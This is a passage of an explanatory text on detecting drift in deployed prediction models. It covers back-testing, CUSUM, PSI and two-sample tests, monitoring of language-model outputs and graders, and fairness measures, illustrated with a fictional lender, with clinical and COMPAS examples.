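The definition is easy to apply when the data change and accuracy falls, but harder when the inputs shift and accuracy holds. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They used 133,814 visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then simulated six years of use on 455,496 later visits. The inputs changed considerably, especially the mix of complaints that brought patients in, yet the AUROC was 0.860 at the start and averaged 0.875 over the six years.

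The model's ranking had not deteriorated, but the hospital would use the model to forecast how many beds it needs by adding up the predicted probabilities, and the average error in that forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.4 beds a day. Williams and colleagues calculated the starting figure from the same two years of data they used to build the model, so it is too low, and part of the increase is not drift. Retraining every six months on newer visits reduced the error to 4.0 beds, which suggests that much of the increase was drift.

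The model had therefore drifted as a forecaster of beds but not as a way of ranking patients. "Validated performance" has no meaning until someone specifies which measure of performance the use depends on. For the lender, that includes calibration. (Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in performance over time, which is broader than a change in P(Y|X).)

The opposite case, in which inputs look unchanged but accuracy falls sharply, is more dangerous. The concept drift in the table is an example, because 200 in every 1,000 of the lender's borrowers still have a missed payment. A model with fixed parameters always gives the same score to the same inputs, so if P(X) stays the same, the distribution of scores does too. No check of inputs or scores could reveal the problem, so the lender would have to wait for outcomes.

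Clear real examples of model drift are hard to find, but *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* comes close. Its model had an AUROC of 0.924 on data from 2020–2023 but only 0.586 on patients from 2024, although just three inputs had shifted much. The share of infections that resisted all the drugs had halved, from 76% to 38%. That alone cannot explain the fall in AUROC, because a change only in how common each outcome is (label shift) leaves the scores of positive and negative cases, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Either the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed or the original estimate was too high. It is difficult to tell which with only 60 patients from 2024.

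*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* found no significant difference in the outcome rate or any of the six inputs between the original patients and 152 later ones. The model still ranked patients well, at 0.88, but its calibration slope was 0.58. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because a sample of 152 can easily miss a real change in the inputs, and a model that fitted its original data too closely would have a low slope on any new patients, even on the first day.

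A third difficulty arises when decisions based on a model change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose the lender phones every borrower with a score between 8% and 10% and offers smaller instalments, and defaults in this group fall from 9% to 4%. The model now seems to predict more than double their actual risk. If the lender recalibrated it to 4%, these borrowers would score too low to be phoned, and their defaults would return to 9%.

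This counts as drift, since the tests measured default without the phone calls. But the loss of accuracy is a sign that the calls are preventing defaults. To judge the model, the lender would need to know how often these borrowers would have defaulted without a call. It could estimate this by, for instance, not calling a random sample of them.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which would then help to confirm the alert. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new model, which is somewhat reassuring. But an earlier version had already been producing alerts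 at all the hospitals, so the comparison does not measure what clinicians would have done without alerts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

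This case shows a model performing poorly in new places, although people sometimes cite it as an example of drift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. Nearly all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. None of these figures compares the same hospital at different times, so the model may have performed poorly at the new sites from the first day.

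Part of the gap also came from a disagreement about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* shows that the measured performance of one locally trained model varied substantially with the definition used.

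Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but differences between sites remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system in Atlanta had to set the alert at a score of 37 out of 100, and the University of Michigan at 14. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

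The study began at each site immediately after the new version went into use, so it cannot show how well the model's performance will last. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Evidence of decay over time

To separate poor transfer to new settings from decay over time, researchers need to test the same model for both. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* does this using PR-AUC, a measure that is higher when a model finds denied claims with few false alarms. The model scored 0.777 on a year of later claims, almost all from medical providers in the training data, but 0.677 on claims from providers not in that data. Moving to unfamiliar providers therefore reduced performance more than the passage of time did.

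Over that year, the model's PR-AUC fell from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 for all twelve months together. Some of this fall came from a drop in the share of claims denied, from 45% to 33%, rather than from decay in the model. PR-AUC tends to fall when the outcome becomes rarer, even if the model ranks claims just as well. AUROC, which does not depend on how common denials are, fell by only 0.035.

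*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months while they were in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time.

| System | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: patients about to deteriorate | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
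| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Calibration deteriorated in all four systems, and in systems A and B it deteriorated well before ranking did. Calibration tended to be worst in months when more inputs were missing or late. Changes in patients' age and other demographics had little association with calibration, so a hospital that monitored only demographics would have missed almost all of the deterioration.

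This is some of the most direct evidence available, but it comes from a single organisation. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff had retrained, so the figures describe models that nobody maintained. Missing data and poor calibration increased over the same period and could share a cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study that found the same general pattern in seven kidney-injury models over nine years. Ranking remained stable, but label shift and concept drift both worsened calibration.

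Old models do not always decay much. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.85. A model trained on patients from 2017 reached 0.88, about the same as one trained on patients from 2013. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to how far it has drifted. However, AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, which tends to last longer than calibration.

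*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* tested three types of model on later loans. On average, the predicted default rates differed from the actual ones by 7 to 8 percentage points, which would be enough to turn many profitable loans into losses at the invented lender. Recalibration removed 64% to 93% of that error, which is consistent with a change mainly in the base rate. But the recalibration used the outcomes of the later loans, which a lender would not have had when it made its decisions.

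## How drift is detected in a deployed model

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare a model's predictions with what actually happened. That requires labels, which the lender gets only after 12 months. Other methods compare current applicants or scores with earlier ones. They need no labels and can detect a change within days, but they do not measure accuracy.

### Back-testing

If a model gives 100 new customers an average default probability of 5%, about five of them should default during the year. The example comes from du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The bank has to decide how far the count can be from five before it doubts the model. If customers default independently of one another, the expected count is the sum of the predicted probabilities pᵢ, and an observed count O lies z standard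 deviations away from it:

z = (O − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If 100 customers each have a 5% chance of default, the expected number of defaults is five and the standard deviation is 2.2. The alert threshold in the lender's risk register is a gap of two percentage points, which here means seven defaults. Chance alone would produce seven or more almost a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the lender refuses 20% of its 10,000 applicants and makes 8,000 loans a month. It would expect 400 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 19. A gap of two points is 160 extra defaults, or eight standard deviations. A rise from 5% to 6.5% would not trigger an alert, although it is far too large to be chance. The same threshold is therefore too strict for a small group of loans and too lax for a large one. (Real counts vary somewhat more than the formula implies, because a recession affects many borrowers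 at once.)

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating all such checks as formal statistical tests with known error rates. One test checks whether a model's performance has dropped from its pre-deployment level by more than a tolerated amount. Another checks whether it has dropped below a required minimum. A model whose AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.75 would fail the first test if the tolerated loss were 0.03, but pass the second if the minimum were 0.70. They also suggest testing whether errors have become more common among particular kinds of patients, since an average can hide a decline in a small group.

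Their position paper on predictive models in medicine cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Rao and colleagues cite the paper in NIST's monitoring report mainly for its account of the shortage of labels.

### Detectors that update with every outcome

A monthly back-test treats each month separately. A change detector instead keeps a running total, so that small signs of trouble can add up. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method is the classic example. Suppose the model predicts 5% for a group of borrowers and the lender wants to know quickly if the true rate has become 9%. After each outcome it updates a sum S:

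S = max(0, previous S + ln(probability of the outcome at 9% / its probability at 5%))

A default adds ln(0.09/0.05), or 0.588, to S, and a repayment subtracts 0.043. While the true default rate is 5%, the repayments outweigh the defaults and S stays near zero. If the rate rises to 9%, S grows by about 0.014 per loan on average. If the lender raises an alarm when S reaches 11.5, false alarms will be an average of at least about 100,000 loans apart, which is a year of lending, and the lender will detect the rise to 9% after roughly 840 outcomes.

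The lender makes 840 loans in about three days, so almost all of the delay comes from the 12-month wait for labels. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured this effect in simulated data. A detector that needed 1,300 observations to flag a change needed 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 observations late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late.

The drift detection method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate and typically raises an alarm when the rate is three standard deviations above its lowest level so far. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part whenever its average differs significantly from that of the newer part. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, tests for a lasting rise in the average.

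It is difficult to say which drift detector is best. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that they generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift. The results also depended on the model being monitored. On one gradually drifting dataset, the detector DDM's false alarms were on average 238,456 observations apart when it monitored a simple probabilistic model (naive Bayes), but only 1,408 apart when it monitored a decision tree. It missed 70% of the real changes with naive Bayes and 40% with the decision tree. A detector's published false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to its false-alarm rate on a different model.

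False alarms do more harm if software responds to them automatically. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) simulated models that learned continuously and restarted from scratch after every alarm. They tested 36 combinations of dataset, model and detector. More false alarms were associated with significantly higher prediction error in 26 combinations and with lower error in only two. Even correct alarms could do harm when the drift was mild, because the reset discarded knowledge that was still useful.

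### The population stability index

Banks that cannot wait for outcomes most often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of a score or an input has moved. The lender sorts its baseline applicants into bands and then calculates what share of current applicants falls into each. If bᵢ is the baseline share in band *i* and cᵢ is the current share, then

PSI = Σᵢ (cᵢ − bᵢ) ln(cᵢ / bᵢ)

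Suppose each of five score bands held 20% of applicants at baseline, and applicants have since become riskier:

| Score band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest predicted risk) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest predicted risk) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.135 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean the lender should rebuild the model. The lender's 0.135 falls in the middle range. The PSI would also be 0.135 if the current shares were in the opposite order and applicants had become safer, so the lender has to look at the bands to see whether applicants became riskier or safer.

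Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the marks to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not base them on sample size or on any probability of error. Two samples from an unchanged population differ by chance, and with B bands and samples of n and m people, the expected PSI is roughly

(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With five bands, the formula gives an expected PSI without drift of 0.08 for two samples of 100 and 0.0008 for two samples of 10,000. It is based on a standard result. When nothing has changed and the baseline shares are known exactly, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is B − 1. The 1/m term accounts for sampling error when the baseline is also a sample.

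The same distribution gives the probability of reaching a given PSI by chance alone. With two samples of 100, PSI exceeds 0.10 about 29% of the time and reaches the lender's 0.135 about 15% of the time. With two samples of 10,000, it stays below 0.002 in 95% of cases. The lender has 10,000 applicants a month, so its 0.135 reflects a real change, though the same figure at a small lender might be only noise.

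Potgieter and colleagues simulated the effects of using fixed thresholds. With ten bands and no change, 24% of samples of 50 people had a PSI of at least 0.25, the level that suggests rebuilding the model. They then simulated a moderate change, with a true PSI of 0.1. The measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. A small bank would therefore often rebuild its model after a change that would rarely lead a larger bank to do so. The larger bank may be right, since under Lewis's thresholds a PSI of 0.1 calls only for investigation.

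Under one proposal, a bank first decides how large a change it can tolerate in any one band, such as five percentage points, and then tests whether the real change is larger. The test's critical value depends on the sample size and the number of bands. In the lender's example, bands 1 and 5 have each moved by ten percentage points.

PSI is also sensitive to the choice of bands. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small band can dominate the total. If a band is empty in one of the samples, the index is infinite.

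### Two-sample tests

PSI is one of many ways to compare two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bands. For every value x, it compares the share of old observations at or below x, F₀(x), with the share of new ones, F₁(x), and takes the largest difference:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|

At baseline, 60% of the lender's applicants were in the three lowest-risk bands, and now 45% are. This is the largest difference at any cut-off between bands, so the KS statistic D is 0.15. For large samples of a continuous score, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36√(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. A D of 0.15 is below the threshold of 0.19 for two samples of 100 but above the threshold of 0.019 for two samples of 10,000, so the KS test leads to the same conclusion as PSI did.

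With enough data, even trivial changes become statistically significant. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but few bankers would consider the change important.

The KS test handles one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in how variables combine. Incomes and debts might each keep the same distribution while the largest debts move to the people with the lowest incomes. Kernel tests compare whole records instead. A kernel k is a measure of similarity between two records, which is near 1 for nearly identical applicants and near 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is defined by

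MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are old applicants, y and y′ are new ones, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the two groups have the same distribution, an old and a new applicant are on average as similar as two from the same group, and the result is zero. To find out whether a larger value could be chance, software pools the records, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD for each split.

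A fourth method is to train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones. The lender labels old applications 0 and new ones 1, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its AUROC on the rest. A value well above 0.5 indicates a change, and the inputs the classifier relies on most show where to look. Oda warns against including any input that always increases with time, such as an application number, because it separates old from new even when nothing else has changed.

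*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared these methods on census records with 14 inputs. For each method, Singh simulated 30 days without change, then ten days in which people's ages gradually increased. The drift results below are for batches of 200 records a day. LSDD (least-squares density difference) is another kernel test.

| Method | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | The same, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, ages up 5 years | Drift days detected, ages up 20 years |
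|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier, alarm at AUROC 0.6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

PSI's daily false alarms follow from its formula. Singh used ten bands, so with batches of 50 and a large baseline, an unchanged input has an expected PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, which is almost at the threshold. The MMD test, with its default kernel, never detected a change to only one of the 14 inputs, which suggests that a test for whole records can be a bad choice when a single field changes.

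Singh's low false-alarm figures for KS, LSDD and MMD are harder to accept. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days out of 30, and more often if any one of 14 inputs can trigger it, but these figures are well below that. They are also the same with and without a correction that should have reduced them. The comparison is therefore better evidence about PSI than about the other tests.

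### What unlabelled data cannot show

Some monitoring tools estimate a model's accuracy without labels, using the model's own predicted probabilities. If the model gives each of 1,000 approved applicants a 4% risk of default, about 40 should default and 960 should repay, so an estimated 96% of the approvals are correct. The same method works for refusals, since an applicant refused at a predicted risk of 15% would have had an 85% chance of repaying.

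These estimates are correct only if the model is still calibrated on the new applicants, which is often what the lender wants to check. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) writes this condition as P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score *s*. If the true risk of the 1,000 borrowers has risen from 4% to 9%, the tool will still report 96% when the true figure is 91%.

Even covariate shift can break this assumption. Suppose a model gives a score of 5% to two equally large groups it cannot tell apart, one with a true risk of 2% and the other with a true risk of 8%. The score is right on average. If new advertising brings in three people from the riskier group for every one from the safer group, the average risk at that score becomes 6.5%. Some models are also poorly calibrated to begin with. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives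 the example of an image classifier whose confidence scores were too close to 0 and 1.

No cleverer use of unlabelled data can solve the problem in general. Suppose P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

1. The unlabelled records X₁, …, Xₙ then have exactly the same joint distribution before and after the change.
2. Any alarm that depends only on those records is therefore equally likely before and after it.

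A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would "detect" such a change 5% of the time. Adding the model's scores does not help.

If a lender assumes pure label shift, it can estimate the new default rate from the model's refusal rate. Suppose the model refuses 60% of future defaulters and 15% of other applicants. If 5% of applicants would default, it refuses about 17% of all applicants. If the refusal rate rises to 19.5%, the lender can solve 0.60π + 0.15(1 − π) = 0.195 for the new default rate π, which is 10%. Dolin and colleagues mention a method of this kind, called black box shift estimation. But a covariate shift could also have raised the refusal rate to 19.5%, in which case the estimate would be wrong.

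In Oda's simulations, a classifier given only the model's inputs found every covariate shift but missed every concept drift. Detectors that tracked the error rate raised alarms after covariate shifts as well as concept drift, which might lead the owner to retrain the model unnecessarily. One of them, DDM, raised alarms in 80% of runs even when the data did not change.

Oda proposes training two classifiers to tell old records from new, one with the inputs alone and the other with the inputs and the outcome. If the second classifier separates them better, P(Y|X) has changed. The method made no mistakes in 40 simulated runs, though with so few runs the true error rate could be as high as 9%. The second classifier needs labels.

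When true labels are slow to arrive, an earlier outcome can help as a substitute. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using hospital readmission within 30 days instead of readmission within 90. The lender could count borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. Once the 12-month outcomes arrive, it would need to check that early missed payments still predict default as well as they used to.

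### Repeated tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the lender tests a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With daily tests, it reaches 79% within 30 days. The same arithmetic applies to testing many measures at once. Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests solves the problem, but it makes each test less sensitive and requires the lender to know the number of tests in advance.

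Sequential tests let the lender check for drift as often as it likes. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen level α, however long it runs.

One way to build such a monitor is to bet against the model, starting with an imaginary fortune of 1. If the model predicts a 5% risk and the lender bets that the true risk is 9%, the lender multiplies the fortune by 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 after each default and by 0.91/0.95 = 0.958 after each repayment. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.8 + 0.95 × 0.958 = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fortune in a fair game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The lender can therefore raise an alarm when the fortune reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the true risk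 is 9% from the start, the fortune takes about 220 outcomes to reach 20.

CUSUM adds and subtracts the logarithms of these multipliers, but never lets its sum fall below zero. The fortune has no equivalent floor, so it shrinks to almost nothing while the model works well. If the risk rose from 5% to 9% after 8,000 loans, the fortune would reach 20 only after almost 7,000 further outcomes. Practical versions therefore start new bets at intervals and divide α among them. CUSUM reacts faster after a long quiet period, but it is certain to give a false alarm eventually, and its threshold controls only how often false alarms occur.

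*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses the betting approach to detect when a model's error rate exceeds a set limit. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies the approach to loan models in a sequential test. The test takes the number of defaults each month as given and examines only which borrowers defaulted. It would raise an alarm if there were a change in how strongly the model's scores relate to default, but not if a downturn multiplied everyone's odds of default by the same factor. A lender using it would therefore need a separate check on the overall default rate.

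Sequential tests are usually slower than naive repeated testing. Oda's had about 20% more delay in one comparison and took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on clear cases in another. On borderline cases, though, the naive tests produced a firm result in 63% of runs, and those results were split almost evenly between the two possible answers.

The guarantee also fails if the game isn't fair, for example because successive errors resemble one another. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes sequential detectors that raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasts, at every threshold tested. It recommends running a monitor on data without drift and reporting how often it raises an alarm. The lender could do this with a few years of loans from a stable period.

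### Language models

The lender can test the letter-drafting tool on fixed inputs. It might write 200 fictional applications, have the tool draft a refusal letter for each one every week, and check whether each letter gives the true reason and invents nothing. Developers call a fixed set of test inputs like this a golden set. Because the applications never change, a lasting change in the results must come from the system or from how the lender grades the letters.

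Passing is still a judgement from a sample, as Alenezi points out. If 190 of the 200 letters were acceptable last month and 180 are acceptable now, the difference is just under two standard errors when the lender treats the two sets as independent samples. The lender learns more by comparing the two letters for each application, because most applications will have the same result both times. A golden set also cannot reveal changes in real requests. If the lender starts to accept self-employed applicants, the tool will have to explain refusals that the 200 test cases do not cover, so the lender should also check a sample of real letters.

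A lender can also look for any change in the outputs, whether or not it affects quality. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test of whether a model's parameters have changed, using only its responses. Besides new training, it lists causes of change such as a different system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save money.

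Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and, every hour, compared the latest 24 responses from each with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They needed a rule this strict because they made hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would have produced hundreds of false alarms. The rule probably misses small changes, and it cannot show whether the letters have become better or worse.

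Many developers assess quality at scale by having a second language model grade the outputs. This adds a source of error, because the grader can be wrong or change. If the share of outputs graded acceptable falls from 95% to 90%, the outputs may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes changes in the model from changes in the grader by repeatedly sending the grader a fixed set of "anchor" items. Because the items stay the same, a change in their grades points to a change in the grader. When neither the model nor the grader had changed, a rolling z-test, which repeatedly compares recent grades with earlier ones, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential betting test raised one in 3% of runs. It also detected 97% of the simulated changes in the grader on the first dataset and between 83% and 100%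 on the second, depending on the type of change. The Page–Hinkley test also controlled false alarms, but it failed to detect when the grader became slightly more lenient.

Anchors show whether a grader has changed, but not whether it was right in the first place. For that, people have to grade some of the letters as well. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how human review and model grading should work together, according to Rao and colleagues. One answer is prediction-powered inference, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) turns into a software library. It uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automatic ones:

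estimate = average automatic grade + average of (human grade − automatic grade) on the letters that have both

Suppose the grader accepts 92% of 1,000 letters. On another 100 letters, chosen at random, it accepts 93 and people accept 88. The grader's acceptance rate on those 100 is 5 percentage points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate is 87%. If people and the grader disagreed about seven of the 100 letters, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the human grades alone. The improvement is modest because even a few disagreements add a lot of uncertainty. A less accurate grader could provide no improvement.

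## What algorithmic bias is and which rules apply to it

People use the word "bias" for at least four different problems with a model, and fixing one may not fix the others.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. If the lender's model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default and 9% do, it is biased in this sense, even if the error is the same in groups A and B.

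The data can also be unrepresentative of the people the model will assess. If only 2% of the lender's past loans went to group B, which now makes up 30% of applicants, the model has little evidence of what distinguishes that group's defaulters from its other borrowers. The labels may be misleading as well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its developers want to predict offences, but the records show only the offenders whom the police identified. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, the police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, that group will look riskier than it is, and a fairness check that uses the same records will be wrong too.

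People also use "bias" to mean a disparity between groups in decisions or errors, which can exist even when the data are representative and the predictions accurate. If group B's applicants default more often, an accurate model will lead the lender to refuse a larger share of them, and collecting more data about group B will not change that.

Whether a lender has discriminated unlawfully is a legal question, and the answer depends on the country or state, the type of loan, the protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, for which the law restricts differences in treatment) and sometimes the lender's intentions. A disparity may be evidence of unlawful discrimination, but no measurement can settle the question.

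### Measuring a disparity

Suppose that 10% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B would default if they received a loan. These percentages are the groups' base rates. In the table, a "positive" is a refusal, so a false positive is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses, and a false negative is an applicant whom the lender approves but who later defaults.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
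|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 700 of 7,000 (10%) | 600 of 3,000 (20%) |
| Selection rate: share of applicants whom the lender approves | 6,160 of 7,000 (88%) | 2,280 of 3,000 (76%) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 420 of 840 (50%) | 360 of 720 (50%) |
| False negative rate (FNR): share of future defaulters whom the lender approves | 280 of 700 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
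| False positive rate (FPR): share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses | 420 of 6,300 (6.7%) | 360 of 2,400 (15%) |

This table uses invented figures to show how the measures relate to one another. A real lender could not complete it, because it would have no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

The selection-rate ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, which here is 76/88, or 0.86. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection procedure may be discriminatory. The lender passes, but this result depends on comparing approvals rather than refusals. It refuses 24% of group B and 12% of group A, which is twice the rate. When approval rates are high, the ratio can stay close to 1 even if one group is refused much more often than the other.

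The two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, so a refusal is equally likely to be correct in either group, and the lender detects the same share of future defaulters in both groups. But the lender is more than twice as likely to turn away a creditworthy applicant from group B as one from group A.

Calibration by group means that the scores are calibrated in each group separately, so that among applicants with a score of 8%, about 8% of those in group A and 8% of those in group B would default. (Chouldechova's definition is weaker and requires only that the two groups have the same default rate at each score, even if that rate differs from the score.)

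Equal predictive value does not guarantee calibration. The lender approves only people with scores of 10% or less, yet 10.5% of the people it approves in group B default (240 of 2,280). If the model were calibrated for group B, no more than 10% would default, so it must understate the risk of some of the group's applicants. Conversely, Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can have different predictive values in two groups if their scores are distributed differently.

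### Why the measures conflict

The gap in false positive rates follows from the other figures in the table. In a group of N applicants with base rate p:

1. There are pN future defaulters, and the lender refuses (1 − FNR)pN of them.
2. For every correct refusal, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. The number of creditworthy applicants refused is therefore (1 − FNR)pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the number of creditworthy applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

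FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for group A and 1/4 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%, for group B. Since PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the difference comes entirely from the first term, the odds of default. Group B's odds are 2.25 times as high as group A's, which makes its false positive rate 2.25 times as high.

Two groups with different base rates can match on all three measures only in extreme cases. Either every refusal is correct, so both groups have a false positive rate of zero, or the lender detects no defaulters.

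Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

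Both findings were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Their false negative rate was lower, which widened the gap. Differences in criminal history explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants' odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and 1.7 times after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

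Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. In the lender's terms, they require three things:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- Future defaulters have the same average score, y, in both groups.
- Creditworthy applicants have the same average score, x, in both groups.

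Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of defaulters, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If future defaulters had an average predicted risk of 40% in both groups, creditworthy applicants would have to average 6.7% in group A and 15% in group B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts every outcome perfectly, giving every future defaulter a risk of 100% and every creditworthy applicant a risk of 0%.

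Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof holds for any method of scoring, so loan officers who estimated risk by hand would face the same conflict.

A lender can reduce disparities in error rates by improving its model's predictions, although the result is sometimes taken to mean that it can't. If the lender improved its model until PPV was 0.8 and FNR was 0.2 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 2.2% in group A and 5% in group B. Group B's rate would still be 2.25 times as high, but the gap would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 2.8, and the lender would refuse 240 fewer creditworthy people in group B each month.

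### Choosing between the measures

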